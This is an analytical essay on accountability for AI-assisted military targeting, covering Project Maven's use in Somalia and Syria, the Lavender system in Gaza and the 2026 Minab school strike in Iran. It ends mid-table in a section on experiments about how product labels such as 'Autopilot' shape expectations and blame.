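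A decision-support system helps people act on such detections. The software company Palantir began developing Maven's, called Maven Smart System, in 2018. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user can select an object the AI has detected, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack. The user still makes the decision, but sometimes very quickly. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

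### Why the team started in Somalia

The deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, wanted Maven in the field by the end of 2017, and its software reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December. Much of the military was resisting the project, but someone on the team knew a commander in Somalia. The country also appealed because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers", as Manson put it in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. Both remarks are about the consequences of a failure for the military, although a mistaken strike would harm a Somali civilian as much as an Iraqi one.

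Pentagon officials publicly presented Maven as an intelligence tool, far removed from targeting. Manson found that its leaders had intended from the start to speed up finding and attacking targets, according to The Economist's review of her book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). Uber and Tesla talked openly about testing, partly because it excused errors, whereas Somalis had no way of knowing that Maven's team was treating their country as a place to experiment.

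In the first trial, the model examined each frame of video separately, so an object it recognised in one frame and missed in the next flickered on the screen. The operators found this distracting and disconnected the software. "It may as well have been in a closet," Manson writes. The team then sent a specialist to work beside the analysts and adjust details, such as whether to mark a person with a box or with a blob that might hide a weapon. During a live raid, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. But Kraus notes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

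Trials are meant to find and fix such faults. A false detection also need not lead to a mistaken strike, since an analyst can ignore it. And better detection could save lives. In one case, a shepherd walked into view just before a drone strike, and an analyst took 40 seconds to notice him. When the team later ran Maven on the same footage, it detected him in less than a second.

The military expanded Maven well before it was reliable. In 2018 it reached more than 60 sites, but in Afghanistan that year the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Models that were right 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan were right only 30 per cent of the time in the green jungle of the Philippines. A targeting system's confidence rating can also be misleading. Another targeting AI, tested by the Air Force, was right about 25 per cent of the time while rating its confidence at 90 per cent,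 Air Force Times reported. Major General Daniel Simpson said this was "not the algorithm's fault", because the Air Force had trained it on the wrong data.

### The vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

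A man named Barakat, 35, later told NPR that he had been in the vehicle with two friends, on the way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, blew off his right arm and damaged his left hand. The US military rejected his claim. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

If Barakat is right, "bug" is still the wrong word, because Maven was being used to detect vehicles and it detected one. The error was treating the people inside as a threat, and Shabibi does not attribute that judgment to the software. Feinberg's account of blame requires a faulty action, and Maven's detection was not faulty, although it helped cause the attack. The software drew attention to a vehicle that everyone had overlooked, so the commander faced a decision that probably would not have arisen otherwise, with little time during the raid to find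 out who was inside.

The military did not accept that it had harmed civilians, so officially there was no failure that could be labelled. Barakat could not have raised the software's role in his complaint, because it became public only seven years after the attack, in Manson's book.

### Civilian deaths before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and The Intercept jointly published Shabibi's investigation. The Intercept ran it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Airwars has tracked strikes in Somalia attributed to US forces since 2007. It compared the minimum number of civilian deaths it had documented in the two years before Maven arrived with the minimum for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, which can be used to calculate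 deaths per strike.

| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes in which civilians were reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths tripled mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rest occurred because strikes killed more civilians on average. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with roughly nine such strikes before and just over thirty after, the difference could easily be chance.

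None of this shows that Maven caused the rise. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which The Intercept (2019) described as lifting Obama-era restrictions on strikes. Those restrictions had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and private contractors became more involved. The looser rules applied for about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period, so they would have raised the later figures even without Maven. Since the operators in Somalia disconnected Maven at first, it can't have influenced every strike after December 2017.

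Still, one would expect a tool built to find targets faster to lead to more strikes. The investigation acknowledges that the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, which makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large number of cases. It correctly reports no evidence that AI reduced harm, but these figures could hardly have revealed a modest reduction while the rules were changing. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", a claim the data neither support nor refute.

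People made fatal errors in Somalia without any known use of AI, as when a US strike killed a woman and a child in April 2018. A secret military investigation, obtained by The Intercept, blamed faulty intelligence and rushed targeting by a team whose members considered themselves inexperienced. The investigator still cleared them because the strike had "complied with the applicable rules of engagement".

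### One name in ten

Unlike Maven, which detected objects, Lavender reportedly assessed people. Yuval Abraham's investigation *Lavender*, published in April 2024 by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on anonymous intelligence officers. They said the system was designed to mark all suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. +972 Magazine reported that the army relied on it almost completely during the first weeks of the war. According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male.

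The sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent. Some of the people it marked had only a loose connection to militants, or none. If it marked 37,000 people, it marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. The army reportedly estimated this rate by checking a sample of several hundred names by hand. If the sample was 300, the true rate could plausibly have been from 7 to 14 per cent, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people.

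The 20-second check would have caught few of these errors because it could rule out only women who had been wrongly marked, not men. One person working at that speed could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. Fifty people sharing the list could have spent 20 minutes on each name and finished in about 31 shifts.

The army's decision to strike homes and accept bystanders' deaths probably killed more civilians than Lavender's errors did. Abraham's sources said the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant. Abraham told Democracy Now! that a second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked men so that the army could bomb them at home at night with their families. Suppose the army bombed 1,000 of these men, and each strike killed one civilian besides the target, far below the reported limit. About 100 of the targets would also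 be civilians, bringing the total to 1,100 civilian deaths. A perfect list would have prevented 200 of them, the 100 wrongly marked men and the 100 people killed beside them. The other 900 would be bystanders killed in strikes on correctly marked militants.

These are illustrations, not estimates of the actual toll, because being marked did not mean being attacked.

### The Israeli military's denial

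The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to pick out militants or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". The IDF said its information systems were "merely tools for analysts", who must independently verify that each target is lawful. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes an IDF statement to the Guardian that called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

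The two accounts are partly compatible, because the IDF was describing what its rules required and the officers were describing what they actually did. Busy officers can treat a database as a target list even if it has no formal status as one. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". But the accounts contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that nobody could fully verify the reports without access to the systems, though the evidence suggested that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

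The label "tool for analysts" resembles Tesla's "driver assistance". If the software only informs, the person who approves a name as a target is responsible for that decision, however little time they had to make it.

### Mistake, policy or wrong

Killing a wrongly marked man is a mistake in the sense that the officer believed he was a militant. But if commanders knew the list's error rate when they approved it for general use, accepting that rate was a policy, much as Meta's choice of threshold was.

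Whether that policy was also wrong depends partly on the law. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to call off attacks if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive relative to the military advantage. The IDF says it directs strikes only at military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. Its defenders can fairly add that the law does not demand certainty, and that analysts working without Lavender also misidentify people. Without an error rate for those analysts, nobody can say whether Lavender was less accurate than they were, though it reportedly produced far more names.

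Human Rights Watch (2024) replied that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, so using them risked violating the laws of war. Proportionality is also a poor defence for the errors themselves, because it weighs harm to bystanders against the advantage of hitting a real target, and killing a man who is not a militant brings no such advantage. The army would have to show that it could not feasibly have checked the names more carefully. The Patriot crew had one minute and thought a missile was coming at them, but an attack on a man asleep at home is rarely that urgent. The critics therefore have the better argument if the account of the 20-second check is accurate.

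Calling an attack a "mistake" describes the intention behind it, but makes it harder to see whether the same procedure is likely to cause another. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, recall an American general telling the Senate that a hospital in Afghanistan "was mistakenly struck", after a bombing in 2015 that killed 42 staff and patients.

### Who agreed, who kept records and who could complain

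Somalis and Gazans had no more chance to consent to these trials than Elaine Herzberg did when Uber tested its car in Tempe. Armies have a better excuse than Uber, since announcing a trial would warn the enemy. But a military can keep a trial secret and still record when it uses AI, let an independent body inspect those records and compensate victims afterwards.

The US military apparently did not keep adequate records even for strikes it had publicly linked to Maven. In February 2024 it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an official told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify threats. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the military accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a condolence letter, but his brother says it paid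 them nothing. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was used in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had described.

Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and says they do not examine the technology used to choose targets. In the Uber case, by contrast, investigators could see from Uber's data how the software had classified Herzberg at each moment before the crash. If nobody records whether a strike used AI, an inquiry can blame the intelligence or the people involved, but it cannot find a fault in the software or rule one out.

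In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, the writer Brian Hudson describes the "error budget" used in software engineering. Once a service fails more often than its developers agreed to tolerate, they stop releasing new versions until they understand why. Hudson finds no equally clear public rule that would make the US military slow down after serious civilian harm. Such a rule would require someone to count the harm and publish the results. In 2025 US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). The command had announced a record 104 strikes in Somalia by the end of November 2026.

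## The Minab school strike, 2026: human error, old data or overreliance on AI

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump said Iran had done it. Unnamed US officials then attributed the strike to human error and old data, and later also to overreliance on the Maven Smart System. The military had tried out early versions of this targeting software in Somalia. A UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. By late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

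### What is known about the strike

The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show that the school was walled off from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school got its own entrances at about the same time, and a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The school also had a website and was active on social media. Anyone who checked the location before the war could have found years of evidence that it was no longer part of the base.

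The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres. At least one of the munitions was an American Tomahawk cruise missile, a weapon Iran is not known to have. Shortly before the missiles struck, teachers had begun calling parents to collect their children, and seven parents were among the dead.

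Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the UN mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Airwars (2026) lists at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more in March. The later, lower counts are probably more reliable, because the first figures came out while workers were still identifying bodies.

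Outsiders could verify little independently. According to AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026), foreign reporters needed Iran's approval and the agency could not reach the site. Amnesty International could not speak directly to witnesses or victims' families because the Iranian authorities had shut down the internet.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Airwars notes that, as of June, the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the IRGC base. But there is strong evidence that the US was responsible, because American forces were attacking the buildings next door with a missile that Iran does not seem to possess. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the strike had hit the school's site.

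### From "done by Iran" to "human error"

On 7 March Trump said the strike was "done by Iran", whose munitions he called very inaccurate. He offered no evidence, and Reuters had reported on 5 March that US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. On 9 March he suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks. On 10 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. The allegation would have mattered legally only if it was true of this school, and journalists who examined the site found no sign of military use.

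Blaming Iran protected the government better than any of the labels in the earlier cases. A government that calls a failure "operator error" still admits that something went wrong on its own side, but saying the strike was "done by Iran" left no American to question and nothing to fix.

On 11 March the press reported that a US military inquiry had preliminarily concluded that the United States carried out the attack. The military had apparently relied on old targeting data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The New York Times (2026) suggested that the data might have been old because the agency had long given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. Trump then made the navy a top priority of the war.

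Officials called the strike a human error, and one press report blamed humans rather than AI, but it was too early to be sure. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or data-processing programs had caused the mistake, and that their findings were still preliminary. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. A group of 46 Democratic senators had already sent a similar request.

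"Human error" also explains little here. The inquiry into the *Vincennes* identified the sailor who had left his device on the wrong setting, but nobody has said publicly who made the error at Minab. It could have been the analyst who did not update the entry, the officer who did not check it, or the managers who gave neither of them enough time. In Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), Sarah Yager, the group's Washington director, said the findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Trump first blamed Iran, then said that "mistakes are made" and that "nobody did that on purpose".

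### The note from 2019

In July CNN reported that users had ignored warnings from military intelligence systems that the information about the target was out of date. In September Bloomberg published a fuller account, in which officials described the strike as a "cascade of preventable failures". They mentioned gaps in the information about the site, cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians, and overreliance on AI. They also said that Trump's demand for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to compile targets.

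凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting on the inquiry, also reports, citing US officials, that intelligence analysts had noticed by 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. According to the officials, some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

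If the officials are right about the note, "outdated data" is a misleading description, because it suggests that the United States did not know about the school when the government had held the correct information for more than six years and kept it where the people choosing targets would not see it. That is closer to organisational negligence than to an individual's slip. As with Patriot's identification failures, the problem was already known but had not been fixed.

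The July and September accounts are hard to reconcile, because in one the systems warned people, while in the other people expected a warning from Maven that apparently never came. Both could be true if the database marked the entry as old but Maven did not display the mark, or if only some staff saw the warning. The difference matters because ignoring a warning can be reckless, whereas failing to notice that no one has checked is more likely to be negligent.

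These officials all spoke anonymously, and different parts of the government have reasons to favour different explanations. An intelligence official might emphasise that Central Command trusted its software too much, while a Central Command officer might blame bad data from the intelligence agencies. Palantir has a commercial interest in the bad-data explanation. The inquiry's records could show which explanation is right, but only the Pentagon has them.

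### "AI recommended it" and "a human approved it"

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials have said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them. Maven combines data from many sources and works with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

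Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a human had made the final decision. His belief is only weak evidence about this strike, because he had retired long before it. It is compatible with Bloomberg's report, since recommending a target and making the final decision are different steps in the same process.

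| Step | What reportedly went wrong at Minab | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence agency records what is at a site | The entry still described the building as military | Officials describing the preliminary findings |
| Analysts update the entry | The 2019 note went into an unconnected system | Unnamed officials |
| Software combines the data and suggests targets | Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg |
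| Staff check the target | Some expected Maven to flag old information | Unnamed officials |
| A commander approves the attack | The approval rested on the old entry | An inference from the other steps, since the inquiry is unpublished |

If this sequence is right, Maven passed on a mistake that was already in the database, and an officer working from a paper list could have done the same. The person who approved the strike, like the nurse in the hospital example, may have been unable to see the mistake. Human approval of the target therefore shows who had the authority to stop the attack, but not whether that person had any reason to.

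The software could still have made the error more dangerous, partly by speeding up targeting. The US military said it had struck 6,000 targets in the first two weeks of the war, and Maven can reportedly help produce 1,000 target packages in an hour. If one database entry in 500 described a site that had since become civilian, a campaign against 100 targets would probably hit no such sites, but one against 6,000 would hit about 12 unless someone caught the errors.

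The other effect is that staff who believe the software looks for old data have less reason to look for it themselves. This differs from the complacency of a test driver who looks away from the road, because the staff may have been working hard on everything except the one check they thought Maven was doing. Palantir's answer suggests that the company never thought Maven was doing it. "Overreliance on AI" therefore describes people and training as much as software, and it doesn't contradict "human error". The March report blamed humans instead of AI, but the facts may not require choosing between them.

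The number of targets did not make checking them impossible either. Spending 20 minutes on each of 6,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or one working week for 50 people. Spending an hour on each would take 150 people a week. Some targets need more checking than others, and these figures leave out the difficulty of finding trained analysts, but the United States had weeks to prepare while it built up its forces before the war.

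### When wrong data excuses an attack

Under the laws of war, an attack that hits civilians because the intelligence was wrong can be lawful if the attacker took proper care. A commander must decide on the information reasonably available at the time, and courts are not supposed to judge the decision by what came out afterwards.

But attackers have that protection only if they take precautions. As in Gaza, the main one is to do everything feasible to verify the target. Under the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties, attackers who are in doubt must also presume that a school is not being used for military purposes. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it accepts the duty to take feasible precautions. Lawfare says these include keeping lists of protected sites up to date, and argues that investigators should consider whether Hegseth's dismantling of the offices that worked to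 reduce civilian harm contributed to the strike.

How much verification is feasible depends on the time available and the danger of waiting. The planners of the Minab strike were under far less pressure than the Patriot crew, because the building had been in the same place for years and the United States chose when to start the war. Pressure from the president to prepare a larger assault may explain why staff skipped a check, but it is a poor legal excuse, since a government could otherwise avoid its duties by setting itself a short deadline.

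The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that a failure to take precautions can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a war crime requires. Whether such a failure is a crime depends on what the people involved knew and did.

| What the people choosing the target did | Likely legal result |
|---|---|
| Checked recent images and other sources, which still pointed to a military site | An honest mistake, and possibly a lawful attack |
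| Relied on an old entry when they could have checked it | A violation of the duty to take precautions, for which the state owes reparation |
| Saw a warning, or knew that nobody had checked, and attacked anyway | Possibly a war crime, if recklessness is enough |
| Knew that the building was a school full of civilians | A war crime |

The public evidence puts Minab at least in the second row. The Asser Institute goes much further, arguing that the failure was so obvious and its result so foreseeable that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff intended such an attack or consciously accepted the risk. That conclusion is too strong if the staff believed the entry was current. The school is easy to see on Google Earth, but staff who never looked would not have seen it there, and whether not looking was reckless depends on why they didn't.

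CNN's report about ignored warnings would move the case towards the third row. The note from 2019 makes the government look worse as an organisation, because one part of it knew about the school, but it helps a prosecutor less, because a crime requires a guilty state of mind in a particular person. Nissenbaum's problem of many hands applies to knowledge as well as to actions, since the analysts who knew about the school may have had nothing to do with the strike, and the officers who ordered it may never have seen the note.

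Iranian media began reporting the attack on the school at 1:47 p.m., and more missiles reportedly hit the area at about 2:30 p.m. Forensic Architecture, a London research group that reconstructed the attack, concluded in July that US forces had a chance to reconsider before those later strikes. About 43 minutes is not long for a local news story to reach the people controlling missiles, and they may have had reason to distrust Iranian reports. But the original mistake cannot by itself excuse another attack after credible news of what the first one hit.

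### The UN mission's finding

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, an expert panel set up by the Human Rights Council, published its report on 17 September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the missile had hit its intended point of impact, the school building, and that the United States had acted recklessly in attacking it. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes the mission's report as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence".

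The mission found that American forces meant to hit the building and recklessly disregarded the possibility that it was civilian. It did not find that they knew they were attacking schoolchildren, so some coverage was misleading in reporting that the mission had found the United States intentionally attacked a school.

The word "indiscriminate" is open to a serious objection, because it usually suggests an attack that is not aimed at anything in particular, and this missile was aimed precisely. The mission's reasoning makes sense if an attack on an unverified building does not count as aimed at a military target, but a critic could reply that this turns almost every failure to verify into an indiscriminate attack. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

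The law on recklessness is also unsettled. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to that court, so a trial there is unlikely.

The mission's evidence was limited too. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that it had interviewed 73 witnesses and examined satellite images, videos and documents, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). That evidence was for the whole report, which mainly concerns the Iranian government's killing of protesters. Iran did not let the investigators into the country, and Shalev reports that they wrote to Washington three times and got no answer. They could therefore establish what a careful attacker would have seen, but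 had little direct evidence of what the American staff saw. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the evidence supports a finding at that standard better than a verdict against any particular officer.

The White House did not address the mission's reasoning. A spokesperson dismissed the Human Rights Council as unserious and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, noting that the United States had withdrawn from the council. Neither the council's failings, real or not, nor Iran's crimes have any bearing on whether anyone checked the building. The mission's report also accused Iran of crimes against humanity.

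### Eight months without a published inquiry

After the preliminary findings leaked, Hegseth promised a thorough investigation. Officials told Reuters that this type of army inquiry can lead to discipline. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN found that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. The Associated Press noted in July that more than 120 days had passed without a final accounting. On 23 October, nearly eight months after the strike, EconoTimes still described the inquiry as unpublished.

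In 1988 the Pentagon released its report on the *Vincennes* within seven weeks. Officials had also got that story wrong at first, but the report let outsiders compare the crew's testimony with the ship's tapes. In the Minab case, the public has had to rely on what officials choose to leak. Some secrecy is reasonable during a war, since a full account could reveal how the United States finds targets. But that risk does not seem to justify refusing to say whether the missile was American.

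No disciplinary action has become public. That may be fair if the inquiry finds that many people made small mistakes and nobody behaved recklessly, and punishing the officer who gave the final approval could make that person what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But without a published finding, the public cannot tell whether this is justified restraint or a failure to hold anyone accountable. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reported that the UN mission also called for full compensation for the victims, but a government that has not accepted responsibility has little reason to pay it.

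### More AI as the remedy for too much AI

By September 2026, Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

| Explanation | Remedy that would fit | What has become public |
|---|---|---|
| Old information about the site | A fresh check of every target before an attack | Tighter procedures and more AI checks |
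| A correct note in an unconnected system | Connecting the systems | No specific repair |
| Too few staff protecting civilians | Restoring the posts | No announced restoration |
| Overreliance on Maven | Training, and checks that do not depend on Maven | More AI checks |
| Recklessness | A published inquiry, individual accountability, compensation | An unpublished inquiry |

More AI could help catch outdated entries in the target database, even if overreliance on AI contributed to the strike. A program that compared recent satellite images with the database might well have detected the painted walls and football pitch in Minab. It would have to use different evidence from the system it was checking. If it read only the old entry, it would confirm the mistake and make the target look better verified.

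Suppose such a program examined the 6,000 targets in the earlier example, correctly flagged 11 of the 12 civilian sites and wrongly flagged one in 20 of the others. It would produce about 310 warnings, of which only 11 would be real. Staff could investigate all of them in a few days, but in a hurry they might learn to dismiss them. If people at Central Command ignored warnings before the strike, as CNN's report suggests, more warnings would help only if each one stopped the attack until someone had resolved it.

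Software cannot easily replace the people the Pentagon cut. An inspector general found that the military no longer had the staff, tools or infrastructure to maintain the policy on civilian casualties that federal law requires. A program can flag a football pitch, but somebody has to find out who uses it and have the authority to remove the site from the target list. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) argues that the law of armed conflict requires the military to learn from the strike and reform. That is difficult if the people expected to learn from the inquiry cannot read its findings.

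The strike has not stopped the Pentagon from adopting Maven across the armed services. Livingstone (2026) recounts in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer warned in March that Minab had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Wider adoption is defensible if the fault lay in the database, since replacing Maven would not remove the old entries. But more commands will then rely on the same software, and some of their staff may assume, as Central Command staff reportedly did, that it checks the age of its data. Palantir has said that this is not its job, so each command will need to assign the check to someone else before approving any targets.

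## What experiments show about labels and blame

Experiments and surveys have found that a product's name affects what people expect of it and that a manufacturer's promise affects whom they blame when it fails. When a person and a machine both make a mistake, people tend to blame the person more, though the difference was small in the most representative sample.

### What drivers expect from a name

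In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone about driver-assistance systems. Each driver heard two of five product names, chosen at random, and said what would be safe to do while using each system (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). The interviewers did not name the manufacturers or explain what the systems did.

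IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports what drivers thought was safe with five Level 2 systems, which require the driver to stay attentive. For Autopilot, 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figure was 33 per cent or less for each of the others (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist), even though Super Cruise was the only one of the five that did not warn drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. Six per cent thought they could take a nap with Autopilot on, against 3 per cent for the other names. About 800 drivers answered for each name, so chance can hardly explain a gap of 15 points.

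The survey measured first impressions, and few of the drivers had used such a system. An owner also sees the manual and the warnings. George McGee, the driver in the Key Largo crash, knew that his Tesla was not self-driving.

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Singer and Jenness had 90 people drive the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, its logos covered. They told one group that the system was called AutonoDrive and the other that it was called DriveAssist.

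All but two of the 90 participants understood that they had to keep watching the road. But before driving, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision in all eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane. In the parts of the drive the researchers analysed, this group kept both hands off the wheel 88 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the DriveAssist group. After the drive, the groups differed on only three of the eight situations. The gap narrowed because the DriveAssist group had become more confident, including about things the car could not do, rather than because the AutonoDrive group had become more cautious.

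When the system unexpectedly handed back control, the AutonoDrive and DriveAssist groups did not differ significantly in how often they took the wheel within four seconds, so the trial does not show that the AutonoDrive name made anyone crash. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the training, which differed between the groups. Both groups received the same basic safety information, but AutonoDrive's materials showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, while DriveAssist's stressed the system's limits. Real marketing similarly combines a name like "Autopilot" with commercials and predictions.

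The British government has also studied these terms, asking about responsibility as well as safety. Moss, Behailu and Jordan (2026) surveyed 2,186 people aged 16 to 75 across the UK in March 2025 for *What Does It Mean?*, a report to the Department for Transport. About half either wrongly believed they could buy a car that drives itself or did not know. People were more often wrong or unsure about whether they could sleep, watch television or use a phone with "Full Self-Driving" than with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", so the word Tesla added seems to help somewhat.

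The survey also described minor collisions with Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise switched on, and asked who was primarily responsible. People got this wrong less often than they misjudged how much attention cruise control requires. Someone can evidently misunderstand a system and still know that the law holds the driver responsible. But a person who knows the law may still think the manufacturer deserves the blame.

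### A promise of 75 or 99 per cent

Another British government report, *Smart Products* (2023), measured blame directly. In five online experiments, 927 people in the UK baked bread in a simulated oven and earned ten pence for each good loaf. While a loaf baked, they could earn a little more by playing a memory game that hid the oven from view. A "smart" sensor was supposed to switch the oven off before the bread burned, but the researchers had programmed it to work only 66 per cent of the time. Afterwards, participants rated how much they blamed themselves, the oven, the manufacturer and the regulator for burnt loaves.

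In one experiment, 100 people read that an oven's sensor could protect their loaves "up to 75% of the time", and another 100 read "up to 99%" for the same sensor. People who saw the lower figure blamed themselves more and the manufacturer less. Those who saw the higher figure thought the oven less risky, but were more likely to say they would return it or complain to the regulator.

The oven experiment is good evidence that words alone can shift blame, because only a number on the screen differed. It also suggests why a manufacturer might like the word "beta", which, like the lower promise, leads customers to expect failures. But a modest promise also makes the product look riskier. Tesla combined a high promise with a modest one in "Full Self-Driving Beta", and the experiment doesn't show which would matter more after a crash. Its results also may not apply to deaths, since the failure it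 tested was burnt bread.

The evidence about the word "smart" is less clear. People who used a smart oven instead of a conventional one blamed themselves less and blamed the oven, manufacturer and regulator more. But only the smart oven had a sensor, so either the label or the sensor could have changed how people assigned blame. The researchers tried to separate the two with a version of the task in which people turned grey squares into green stars. This version included the same protection as the smart oven but did not tell people about it, and the protection did not change how much they blamed the device. The researchers concluded that the difference in blame came from advertising the feature. They may be right, but a better test would give everyone the same oven and sensor and call only some of the ovens smart.

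Asking people how many loaves the sensor had "saved", instead of how many had "burned", made no significant difference to blame once the researchers allowed for how risky people thought the oven was.

### When the driver and the car both fail

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the first one's mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, as in the Tempe crash, participants blamed the human more.

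| Study | Participants | How the crash was presented | Extra blame for the human, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
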